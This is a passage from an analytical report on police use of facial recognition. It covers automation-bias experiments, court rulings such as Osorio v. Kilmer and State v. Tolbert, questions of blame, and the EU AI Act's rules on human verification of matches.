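Stewart and Kukucka propose hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Their experiment shows why this might help, but did not test it. Mueller and colleagues' results suggest that hiding scores could backfire if the software's verdict stays on the screen. Half of their participants saw a similarity score and knew the threshold, while the others saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups told faces apart equally well, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "same". The software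 also swayed them as much on close calls as on clear ones, whereas a score near the threshold made the other group more cautious.

These findings are compatible, since a reviewer could first judge the faces without a score or verdict, then see a score with an explanation of the scale. But an unexplained "93% match" can make a reviewer more confident without showing whether the case is borderline.

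To test a warning about errors, Barragan and colleagues ran a second experiment with 497 people, telling some that the system was right 95 per cent of the time and others 65 per cent. The labels were again unrelated to the truth. The table compares the results with those from the first experiment, where people were given no accuracy figure. All the pairs included a masked face.

| What people knew about the system's accuracy | False matches accepted with a "same person" label | False matches accepted with a "different people" label |
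|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 13% |
| "95 per cent" | 32% | 21% |
| "65 per cent" | 29% | 24% |

Barragan and colleagues conclude that the information reduced the label's influence. The gap between the columns did shrink, but mostly because people accepted more of the pairs labelled "different people". An innocent suspect needs the reviewer to reject the software's false match, and the first column hardly changed. The comparison is also between two experiments with different participants. The results are therefore weak evidence that a warning protects anyone from arrest.

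### How far volunteers resemble detectives

Volunteers can probably match faces about as well as many police users. The passport officers tested by White and colleagues did no better than students, and few police users have formal training. Only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed training in it, according to a US government report cited by Stewart and Kukucka. Experience helps only if people find out when they were wrong, and a reviewer who rejects a candidate may never learn whether that was right.

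Volunteers may be more prone to automation bias than professionals, because little depends on their answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares experiments on AI advice in other fields, such as predicting whether an offender will commit another crime. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work like their own, as they did in all four experiments that found no bias. However, Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. Detectives care more about the result than online volunteers, but they may also badly want a suspect.

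In most experiments, false matches are also far more or less common than in a reviewer's work. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which people missed about 25 per cent of mismatched pairs when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50 per cent when only a tenth were. In London, officers may miss a false alert from live facial recognition partly because such errors have become so rare. Someone reviewing a long candidate list has the opposite problem, since nearly every face on it is the wrong person's.

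The biggest difference from police work is that the volunteers could only look at faces. A detective can call the suspect's employer, request phone records or ask about a scar. None of these experiments measured whether people who accept a match go on to look for evidence against it, which police often failed to do in the known wrongful arrests. To measure that, researchers could give working detectives identical case files, add a face match to half of them, and record which detectives ask where the suspect was on the day of the crime.

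## Florence, Kentucky: a court on what a detective owes before relying on a match

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a lawsuit to proceed against a detective who allegedly looked for no evidence beyond a face match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote in the case, *Osorio v. Kilmer*, that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling means the detective may have to pay damages.

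### The cheque and the arrest

At this stage, Meredith had to assume that the plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, was telling the truth. He has not yet decided what happened. Diario Judicial, an Argentine legal news site, summarised the allegations and the judge's reasoning in detail.

On 30 August 2024 a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using a Texas driving licence. The cashier thought the licence was fake and refused, and the man left. The bank's cameras had a clear view of his face.

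Detective Ryan Kilmer of the Florence police ran a face search on a still from the video. The software returned a booking photograph of Osorio and a Facebook profile in the name of Yony Smith Npoles Charon. Kilmer concluded that the profile was Osorio's, though it is unclear why. One man may use two names, but the software could also have found two different men, in which case at most one of them could be the man at the bank.

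The still was much better than the dark, partial images in the Detroit and Jacksonville Beach cases, and it should have been good enough to rule Osorio out. He and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair, but pictures in the court file show different head shapes, haircuts, features and complexions.

To get an arrest warrant, Kilmer swore that he had found the booking photograph using "investigative tools", had compared it with the video, and had seen that the men matched. He did not mention facial recognition. Under his department's policy, a match is a lead and cannot establish probable cause without further investigation.

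Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025. ID Tech gives the year as 2024, but Diario Judicial takes its date from the court's opinion. Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, spent 15 days in custody, during which officers moved him to Kentucky. A grand jury indicted him in March on two charges of possessing a forged document. Prosecutors dropped the case permanently in May, after he showed he had been at work in Nebraska when the man went to the bank.

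### Why the warrant did not protect the detective

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires searches and seizures to be reasonable, which ordinarily means police need a warrant supported by probable cause (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution under section 1983, the federal law that lets people claim damages from officials who violate their constitutional rights.

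A valid warrant is normally a complete defence for the officer, because a judge has decided that there was probable cause. The defence fails if the officer misled the judge, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and the deception was material, meaning that the application would not have shown probable cause without it.

Meredith found that Osorio had alleged all of this. Most of Kilmer's statement described the crime, and only the "investigative tools" and the supposed likeness connected Osorio to it. The department's policy had warned Kilmer not to rely on the software alone. He relied on it alone anyway and did not tell the judge who issued the warrant. ID Tech reported that Meredith saw "good reason" to think the judge would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture".

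Police departments may worry that writing a policy exposes their officers to lawsuits. A template from the Kentucky League of Cities' *Facial Recognition* (2023) includes a clause meant to prevent this, which states that the policy does not increase an employee's civil liability and that a breach can lead only to internal discipline. Florence may not have used this template, but such a clause would probably not have helped Kilmer, because Meredith used the policy as evidence of what Kilmer knew and did not hold that breaking it was itself unlawful.

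Kilmer cited *Snyder v. United States*, in which the federal appeals court for the region held that failing to verify information does not by itself make an arrest unlawful. Meredith found that case different because nobody had accused the officer in *Snyder* of misleading a judge, and because the officer's information came from an FBI file. In Meredith's view, failing to check the FBI's work is materially different from failing to check AI output.

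The first reason is stronger. In the cases of Robert Williams, Robert Dillon and Angela Lipps, the detective received the match from another police agency. A detective in that position could argue that he relied on fellow officers, much as the officer in *Snyder* relied on the FBI, but he would still have no excuse for misleading the judge.

The malicious prosecution claim concerns the time Osorio spent in custody after the arrest. Prosecutors decide whether to charge, but an officer can still be liable if the material he or she gave them was deliberately or recklessly misleading. Meredith allowed this claim for the same reasons as the first.

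### Qualified immunity and the Magic 8 Ball

Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages personally unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. Plaintiffs usually have to find an earlier ruling on similar facts. Kilmer argued that Osorio had cited no case in which a court held it unconstitutional to base probable cause on facial recognition alone.

If courts always required such a case, the first people harmed by any new police technology could never win damages. Meredith held that general principles were enough here. Earlier rulings in the region had established that officers may not base probable cause on unreliable evidence (*Rieves v. Town of Smyrna*) or obtain an arrest through recklessly false statements (*Tlapanco v. Elges*). The Institute for Justice (2025), a law firm that represents people suing officials, won a similar ruling for a woman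 whom police arrested despite obvious signs that she was the wrong person.

Meredith added that Kilmer would lose even without those precedents, because any reasonable officer would have known his conduct was unlawful. To illustrate, he imagined a detective investigating a bank robbery with a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. The detective walks down the street and asks it about each person he passes. It answers "My sources say no" for the first person and "You may rely on it" for the second, so he requests a warrant for the second and tells the judge he used "investigative tools".

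Meredith conceded that facial recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but wrote that trusting it without question is not very different in principle from trusting the toy that way.

This is wrong as a comparison of evidence. The toy is equally likely to point to the guilty and the innocent, so its answer should not change anyone's opinion. In the earlier worked example, a match raised the chance that a person was the culprit from one in 20 million to about one in 22. At the strictest setting, it raised the chance to four in five, which is better evidence than many witnesses can give.

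The comparison works better as a criticism of the detective. If Kilmer did not ask about the database or the threshold, he could not know how strong his match was. The judge who issued the warrant could not know either, because Kilmer had not told him there was a match.

The software's mistakes are also harder to catch than the toy's. The toy would usually pick somebody who looked nothing like the robber, and an officer could see the mistake by glancing at the video. A face search selects people who look like the suspect, so a detective who checks by eye will often agree with it. Osorio's case was unusual because, on his account, the two men did not look alike. Meredith wrote that this made the wrong even more obvious. The argument that the wrong was obvious would be weaker against a detective who had honestly compared two very similar faces.

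### How far the ruling goes

Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and Meredith said that immunity could still protect him if the evidence shows he did more than Osorio alleges. Meredith gave Kilmer 14 days to answer an expanded version of the complaint and scheduled a hearing for 19 November to review the timetable. Officials can usually appeal a refusal of immunity before trial, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges.

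Judge Judith Levy had reached the opposite result in Porcha Woodruff's case in Detroit 15 months earlier. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) quotes her view, from that ruling, that face searches "may be fundamentally unreliable". But Detective LaShauntia Oliver had both the match and a witness who had picked Woodruff from a lineup. Insurance Journal reported that Oliver was also not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out.

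Under the two rulings, a detective who relies on a match alone may have to pay damages, but one who adds a lineup may not, even though the witness may have chosen the suspect for the same resemblance that misled the software. Dillon's lawsuit could test whether such a lineup counts as corroboration. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) reports that the warrant for his arrest was based on a match and a lineup choice. However, he also alleges that the detective withheld evidence in his favour, so he could win without a ruling on the lineup.

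### State v. Tolbert

In a murder case in Cleveland, Ohio, police relied on a facial recognition match to search a home, and the defendant wants the court to exclude what they found. Appeals judge Calabrese (2025) describes the investigation in *State v. Tolbert*.

On 14 February 2024 a street camera filmed a man shooting Blake Story, who later died. The footage was not clear enough to identify the gunman, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). Detectives used other cameras to trace him to the area around an apartment building. Six days later they saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave that area and go to a shop.

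Investigators sent stills from the shop's video to a regional intelligence centre, which searched for the suspect's face with Clearview AI. The result led them to Qeyeon Tolbert, who lived in the building and was on parole. The search had returned "multiple photos of multiple people", according to testimony the ACLU quotes.

Detective Michael Legg told the judge who issued the search warrant only that police had "received an identification" through the "Fusion center", the regional intelligence centre. He did not mention facial recognition or the notice on the report that results were leads that investigators had to verify independently. Police searched Tolbert's apartment and found a black Adidas tracksuit and a pistol. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* reports that police say the pistol was the murder weapon.

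In January 2025 the trial judge excluded the evidence, comparing the intelligence centre to an anonymous informant who had admitted being unreliable. The appeals court reversed that decision in September, but it did not rule that the warrant was valid. It found that the trial judge should first have decided whether Legg's statement was false or misleading. Under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, a defendant must prove that the officer misled the judge knowingly or recklessly, and that the rest of the statement does not show probable cause. In Ohio case law, recklessness means the officer had serious doubts about the truth of what he wrote.

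The trial court then ruled for Tolbert again, and the state appealed a second time. That appeal was pending in April 2026, when the ACLU and other groups filed their brief supporting him. They argue that the supposed identification was misleading and that the remaining facts were too weak to justify a search.

That argument is less convincing than Osorio's. The software probably identified the man on the shop's camera correctly, because a chance lookalike from Clearview's billions of images probably wouldn't have lived in the building police were watching. But the search only identified the man in the shop. The evidence that he was also the gunman was the detectives' comparison of build, clothing and walk, and the gunman's route. Tolbert's lawyers dispute the route, saying that video from the night of the murder shows the gunman entering and leaving another building.

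A search warrant also depends more on the place to be searched than on the suspect's name. Legg stated that the gunman ran towards the building and that a man resembling him used its front entrance six days later. A court might find that enough to justify searching the apartment, even without Tolbert's name.

Legg could have written that a face search had suggested several people and that one of them was on parole in the building. That would have been honest and probably more persuasive than an unexplained "identification". Instead, his vague wording has put at risk the evidence against a man who may be guilty.

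Vague wording can also hide a face search from the defence. Criminal Legal News gives a similar example, a report saying only that officers identified a vehicle after reviewing video and investigating further, without mentioning the software. A defendant who doesn't know about a search cannot argue that an officer concealed it from the judge. Tolbert's lawyers could challenge the warrant because the prosecutor eventually disclosed the search. But the ACLU cites a Washington Post investigation of more than 1,000 cases in 15 states, which found that police routinely did not tell defendants about such searches.

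### When a user is to blame

Legal liability and moral blame can differ. Qualified immunity depends partly on what earlier courts have decided, but Osorio's arrest would have been just as wrong if he had been the first person jailed over a face match.

Philosophers since Aristotle have tied blame to knowledge and control. A user of facial recognition has the relevant knowledge if he understands that the software can return a lookalike, and he has control if he can check the match before anyone is harmed. To be blamed, he must also have a duty to check. A clerk who files the search report could phone the suspect's employer to check the match, but that is normally the detective's job.

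Ignorance excuses a user of facial recognition only if they had no good reason to know better. A detective who never asks what a match score means is partly to blame for not knowing.

Lack of training may excuse an officer for taking a match too seriously at first, but not for ignoring a valid driving licence. Both Cleveland police employees involved in the Tolbert search testified that they had received no training in facial recognition, Techdirt reported. An untrained officer may believe that a score of 93 per cent means a 93 per cent chance of guilt. But every officer knows that two people can look alike and that an innocent suspect may have an alibi.

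An officer who arrests a suspect after a tainted lineup is easier to excuse than Kilmer. Police have long treated a witness's choice as independent evidence, and it takes some knowledge of probability to see why it adds little after a face search. An officer who did not know this and told the judge everything would deserve little blame. Oliver is harder to excuse because she knew about the tattoo, as is the detective in Dillon's case, who allegedly knew about the licence plate search. Dillon had also offered to cooperate, according to WUWF.

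This excuse is also getting weaker, because detectives in Detroit have had to learn about the problem since the 2024 settlement, and those in Indiana have had to since the state changed its law in 2026.

A police chief who sets no rules makes officers more likely to arrest an innocent person in every case that involves a match, though he does not choose which person. He knows that his detectives receive matches, or could easily find out, and writing rules is part of his job. He could start from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy, which allows only algorithms that NIST has evaluated. The policy also requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, although it leaves each department to set the percentage.

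Angela Lipps has sued the city of Fargo and Detective Lucas Heck for $10 million, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. In its reply, the city admits that its police had no formal written policy on facial recognition and no in-house training. It says that other agencies ran the searches and argues that any fault belongs to Lipps or to others outside its control. The city and Heck also deny that he presented the match as a positive identification or relied on it alone.

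Lawyers often list every available defence at this stage, so the city may not seriously intend to blame Lipps. Its point about the other agencies deserves an answer, because West Fargo's police could have described the result more carefully. But even without control over West Fargo's software, Fargo's chief could have required his own detectives to find other evidence before seeking an arrest, whoever had run the search.

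A vendor usually knows nothing about the suspect and cannot check an alibi, so it bears little blame when a detective fails to do so. But it is fully responsible for how its product displays results. Vendors know that a similarity score is not a probability, and they could remove the percentage sign or explain the scale next to the number. Biometric Update reported that a former casino guard in Reno described an alert with a confidence of at least 99.7 per cent, though a casual look showed that the match was wrong.

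Warnings reduce the vendor's blame but do not remove it. Clearview tells customers that its results are not definitive, which is true and gives police fair notice. A warning in a user agreement helps much less if the officer sees only a large percentage on the screen. A vendor that knows officers misread the number and keeps displaying it shares responsibility for the arrests that follow.

### The moral crumple zone

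The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish worries that the nearest human similarly absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left unprepared pilots in control.

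On the facts alleged, Kilmer is a poor example of this. The pilots had only minutes to understand what was happening, while Kilmer had a clear picture, a written warning from his own department, and plenty of time to find out where Osorio had been. Blaming the software for this arrest would be "moral outsourcing", which means attributing a human decision to a machine.

Richard Jager, the Reno officer who arrested Jason Killinger, fits Elish's description better. His department had no policy on facial recognition, and he testified that its custom was to accept the casino's matches, according to Biometric Update. His sergeant told him to make the arrest, but Jager still took "full responsibility" in his testimony. If a court held only him responsible, a rookie would take the blame for a practice his superiors had allowed.

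But Jager did have control. He was holding a valid licence in Killinger's name and could have let Killinger go. Elish's argument is a good reason to look beyond the officer, but it does not clear him. Blaming one party need not reduce another's blame, so finding the city responsible for the lack of training would not make Jager's decision any more reasonable.

The law makes it easier to pursue only the officer. To hold a city liable, a plaintiff must show that the city's policy, practice or lack of training caused the violation, which requires evidence about many cases. The vendor is usually not a defendant. Qualified immunity can then protect the officer too, leaving the victim with nothing. This happened to Woodruff, who had sued only Oliver.

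### Whether AI dilutes police accountability

Elish fears that one person will take too much of the blame, but the legal scholar Jeffrey Vagle worries that AI dilutes police accountability, which suggests that nobody will take enough. Officers may defer to a tool instead of using their own professional judgement, and the tool can make it harder for anyone else to see how they reached a decision.

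The cases partly support Vagle. Fargo points to the agencies that ran the searches, and police elsewhere have pointed to the prosecutors and judges who approved their requests. But Kilmer and Legg both used wording that hid the software from a judge, who therefore could not ask how good the match was.

But police spread responsibility and wrote vague warrant applications long before they had facial recognition. To show that AI makes accountability worse, researchers would need to compare these cases with wrongful arrests that began with a mistaken witness or an informant. *Osorio* is also evidence against the strongest version of Vagle's claim, because Meredith applied ordinary rules about honesty and probable cause to a new technology and refused to let the detective use the technology as an excuse.

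Facial recognition could make police easier to hold to account. Unlike a detective's hunch, a search can leave a record of the probe image, the candidates and their scores. Under Kentucky's model policy, departments are to keep records of every search and follow the rules on evidence that favours the accused. If Kilmer had attached such a record to his application, the judge could have seen that the software had returned two names, and could have compared the faces himself.

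## The European Union's rule that people must check matches

An innocent man had already spent 15 days in custody when the court in Kentucky considered whether Detective Kilmer should have checked a match. The European Union has tried to require such checks in advance. Its AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter duties for riskier AI systems, forbids users to act on many face matches until at least two people have verified them. But national law can exempt the police, and this part of the Act does not apply until December 2027.

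### Which systems the Act covers

The two-person rule covers "remote biometric identification". The text that the Council of the European Union published in 2024 defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Live facial recognition and retrospective searches of security video both fit the definition. A passport gate probably does not, because the traveller stands in front of the camera and claims an identity.

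The Act classes these systems as high-risk. It exempts some systems that do only preparatory work and pose no significant risk, but a vendor is unlikely to qualify by arguing that its software only produces leads for a person to check. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) from the European Commission, the EU's executive. These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

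### What vendors and users must do

Article 14 of the Act requires vendors, which it calls "providers", to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and reject it. Vendors must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias.

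Article 13 requires instructions that state how accurate the system is and, where applicable, help users interpret its output. A vendor that displayed "93% match" without explaining the scale would have trouble meeting that requirement.

Article 14 also bars users of remote biometric identification from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

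The second reviewer is not compulsory for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. Police are therefore not automatically exempt, and an exemption would not remove their other duties. But a country could require two reviewers before a shop ejects a customer and only one before police arrest a suspect. The only justification given in the Act's preamble is the "specificities" of these fields. An exception for emergencies would have been enough, because an officer chasing an armed man may not have time to find a colleague, but a detective who spends months on a theft does.

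Article 26 sets the duties of users, or "deployers". They must assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority and support to do it. They must also ensure that the images they submit, to the extent that they control them, are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Phone photographs of a computer screen, which Robert Dillon's lawyers believe police used in their search, might fail that test. Users must normally keep the system's logs for at least six months. A private business must also tell people that it is using such a system on them, so a European pharmacy could not legally hide its face searches as Rite Aid did.

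Police who search for a particular suspect or convicted offender after the event must request authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours. But they do not need authorisation to make the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. Most of the American wrongful arrests began with that kind of search, in which police tried to identify a face on video.

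Article 26 also bars police from making any decision with an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of a retrospective search. Article 5 applies the same ban to live facial recognition, which police may use only for a few purposes, such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes.

### When each duty begins

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The law firm Steptoe (2026) notes that the change did not suspend duties already in force.

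| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| No adverse police decision based solely on a live match (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4, as amended) | 27 July 2026 |
| Design for oversight, awareness of automation bias, two-person check (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 |
| Trained reviewers, and no adverse police decision based solely on a retrospective match (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |
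| Articles 14 and 26, for older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Articles 14 and 26, for older systems in private use | Only after a significant change in design |

The last two rows matter most in practice. A police force whose software was on the market before December 2027 may have until August 2030 to comply, while a shop with such software may never have to. The European Union treats every copy of a model as old if the vendor sold the first one before the deadline, so a shop could buy such a system in 2029 and use it without a second reviewer. Vendors update their algorithms often, so whether a system must comply depends largely on which updates count as significant.

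The amended law also weakened the duty to train staff. Since 2025, vendors and users had been required to do their best to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. They must now support staff in developing that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level.

### Two officers and one screen

Two trained officers in a police force bound by the two-person rule might glance at the same screen, see two faces and a score of 93, and agree that the faces match. Whether they had complied would depend on what "separately verified" means.

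The preamble supports a lenient reading. It says the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, that one of the two people may be the system's operator, and that automatically logging their separate verifications could be enough. On this reading, two officers might satisfy the rule by each pressing a button to confirm the match.

A stricter reading is more convincing. The Commission's original 2021 proposal required two people to verify a match, and legislators later added the word "separately". Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should judge the duty on automation bias by this standard. On this reading, the officers have broken the rule because they looked at the match together and only glanced at it, which is hardly verification. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that guidelines on the duties of vendors and users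 would come later, and these may settle the point.

Even under the strict reading, a breach would be hard to prove. The logs must show when each use of the system began and ended, which database it searched, which image produced the match and who verified it. They do not have to show whether the reviewers saw the score or heard each other's answers. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look for signs of inattention in the time stamps, but they add that a single decision rarely proves bias. A regulator would have a better case against a force whose officers had confirmed hundreds of matches, each within seconds.

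They also point out that judging whether oversight failed requires knowing the right answer, which is often disputed, for example when an algorithm selects job applicants. This is less of a problem with face matches, because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact that fingerprints or an alibi can often settle.

The rule, which requires at least two people to confirm a match, also does not say what happens if a third disagrees. At the Peppermill casino in Reno, the first guard accepted Jason Killinger's licence, but the guard's colleagues overrode him. If the rule had applied there, two of those colleagues could have satisfied its wording by confirming the match.

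### What the second officer adds

In the strictest band that Edakoth and colleagues tested, a single reviewer accepted 21 per cent of false matches. If a second reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, both would accept about 4 per cent:

0.21 × 0.21 = 0.044

Real reviewers' mistakes are related, because both see the same two faces and a close lookalike can fool anyone. Suppose that one false match in five is so close that 85 per cent of reviewers accept it, and that only 5 per cent accept each of the others (invented figures that also average 21 per cent). Two reviewers working apart would then both accept about 15 per cent:

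0.2 × 0.85² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.147

If the second officer simply goes along with the first, the figure stays at 21 per cent.

A cue that both officers can see also makes their mistakes more frequent. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, a "same person" label raised the share of different-person pairs that people accepted from 19 to 25 per cent. If two people saw the label but otherwise made unrelated mistakes, the share that both accepted would rise from 3.6 to 6.3 per cent. The label would then increase the errors that both people make by about three quarters, compared with about a third for one person. The second check still helps if the second officer actually examines the pair and does not know the first one's answer, but the officers in the example meet neither condition.

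Requiring two confirmations also loses more correct matches. Reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment accepted 67 per cent of true matches, so two people with unrelated mistakes would both accept only 45 per cent. In the earlier worked example, with 10 wrong candidates and 0.475 right ones, two ideal reviewers would leave 0.44 wrong and 0.21 right:

0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.44) = 32 per cent

The person they approved would still be about twice as likely to be innocent as guilty. A second officer who phoned the suspect's employer would protect the innocent better than one who looked at the same faces, and the word "verified" does not rule out such a call.

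### "Solely" in Europe and in the United States

Article 26 of the Act bars decisions based solely on a match. This should require police to find corroboration, but the Act does not define what else they need. If a reviewer's opinion counts as separate evidence, the check required by Article 14 would also satisfy Article 26, and police could arrest somebody after two reviewers briefly looked at the match and agreed with it. It would be more sensible to treat the reviewers' opinions as part of the match.

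American states have had the same difficulty. Washington's 2020 law bars police from using a face match as the sole basis for probable cause. It also requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions, as quoted in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022). Maryland's 2024 law goes further and requires additional, independently obtained evidence. Virginia's 2022 law bars police from citing a match at all to establish probable cause for a warrant.

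Robert Dillon's case tests these laws well because police had both a match and a witness who picked him from a lineup. Washington's wording would probably have allowed the arrest, since the match was not the only evidence. In Maryland the outcome would depend on whether a court wrongly considered the lineup independent of the match. Virginia's rule could make this problem worse, because a judge who sees only the lineup cannot know that a face search produced the suspect, and so has no reason to doubt the witness.

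Indiana's new ban on holding a lineup without other evidence deals with the problem directly, as does Detroit's settlement. A rule that specifies what other evidence is required is harder to evade than one that forbids relying "solely" on the software. The state laws have one advantage over the European rule on retrospective searches because they already apply.

### Green's case against oversight rules

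Green argues that rules like Article 14 cannot work because people cannot do what the rules require. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals on government algorithms, including the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise the official's freedom to disagree with the machine, and seven require oversight to be "meaningful".

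He finds fault with all three approaches. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody approve each one. Letting people disagree with an algorithm does little good if they reject its good advice and follow its bad advice. To provide "meaningful" oversight, officials are supposed to understand the algorithm and weigh its output against everything else they know. But explanations can make people trust wrong answers more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

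A more basic objection is that agencies buy an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging the algorithm's answer can be harder than doing the original task.

Green believes such rules also do harm, because they reassure the public that a flawed system is safe if a person checks it, and they shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the employee who used it. His example is the arrest of Robert Williams, for which Detroit's police chief and the three companies behind the software blamed the investigators. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, and thinks police should not use facial recognition at all.

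His objection about difficulty is strong when the reviewer only compares faces, but much weaker when the reviewer can investigate. Williams's detective did not need to outperform an algorithm or understand neural networks to find out where Williams had been on the day of the theft, which the software could not determine.

The worry about blame is partly justified. *Computer Says No*, by Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), describes how employees usually have no say in whether their organisation adopts an algorithm, yet remain responsible for the decisions they make with it. They must often also make those decisions faster than before. Adensamer and colleagues argue that people can be responsible for such decisions only if they have the skills and knowledge to question the system.

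Under the AI Act, the deployer is normally the police force, not the individual officer, so a force that gives reviewers too little training or authority itself breaks Article 26. But the express duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias falls only on vendors, who control the screen and the instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share this duty because they control workload, time pressure and the choice of staff, which also affect the bias. They also warn that vendors may treat the duty as only a duty to notify. A warning in a manual would do little for an officer with 30 matches to check in an hour.

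### Proof before purchase

Green would instead require an agency to explain in writing, before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, why the algorithm is suitable and respects people's rights. The agency would also need evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm effectively and that they make better decisions with it. It would publish the document and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

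Few police forces could pass that test today. A force would need to know how often its software returns the wrong person from the kinds of images it submits, how many of those errors its reviewers catch, and how many cases the searches solve. Detroit's police, for example, do not have figures on how many cases their searches solve.

The AI Act includes a weaker version of the idea. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and must normally send the results to a regulator. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system, but the Act does not require evidence that this oversight works, and the public does not vote on the system.

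Public approval also has limits, since a city council may approve a poor system after a frightening crime or reject a good one. Evidence that reviewers catch most errors would not help the person whose match they got wrong, so somebody would still have to check each case. Green partly accepts this, since he does not want governments to rely on algorithms without any human judgement.

### When people do catch the machine's mistakes

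There is good evidence that officials sometimes notice bad advice. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. Staff needed a supervisor's permission not to investigate when the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or higher.

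A technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what those scores should have been. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override it. They did not know about the fault, so they must have been responding to something else about the case.

The most likely explanation is that the staff had heard or read what the caller reported and could look at the family's records themselves. A reviewer who sees only two photographs and a score has no such information. The study is therefore better evidence for giving the check to a detective with a case file than for having a second person look at the screen. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, so the result does not show how staff would handle a large and convincing error.

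Experiments on face matching support a similar compromise. Reviewers missed some false matches but rejected most of them, so abolishing review would expose many more innocent people to arrest. Green is right that review does not make an unreliable system acceptable, but his demand for evidence is compatible with the Act's requirement for reviewers. A police force could start to meet both by testing its staff on searches with known answers, using their normal screens, and counting how many false matches they accept.

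## Is human use, not the model, the main safety problem?

The AI Act puts duties on both the companies that build face search software and the people who act on its results. Some writers think the second group deserves far more attention. They argue that AI safety debates focus on what happens inside the models, while most of the harm comes from what people do with them. One of their examples is Randal Quran Reid, who spent six days in a Georgia jail over thefts in Louisiana, a state he says he had never visited.

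### Randal Quran Reid and "moral outsourcing"

In June 2022 four men used a stolen card number to buy designer handbags worth more than $12,500 from a shop in Metairie, Louisiana. According to Reid's *Complaint for Damages* (2023), Detective Andrew Bartholomew of the Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office took stills from the shop's video. On 18 July he swore that "a credible source" had told him one of the men was Reid, and that Reid's driving licence photo appeared to match. A judge signed a warrant that afternoon. The complaint alleges that the credible source was facial recognition software, probably Clearview AI, and that Bartholomew had no other evidence.

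On the same day he swore a nearly identical statement against another man. Both statements identified their subject as the heavyset Black man who had come to the shop on 22 June. Two of the thieves came that day, so both might have fitted the description, but a judge could not tell from the wording which of them Reid was supposed to be.

Baton Rouge police then repeated the error. They were looking for a man who had bought a $2,800 Chanel bag with a stolen card, and they obtained their own warrant for Reid. Their spokesperson later said they had "trusted the information" from Jefferson Parish and did not know what methods it had used.

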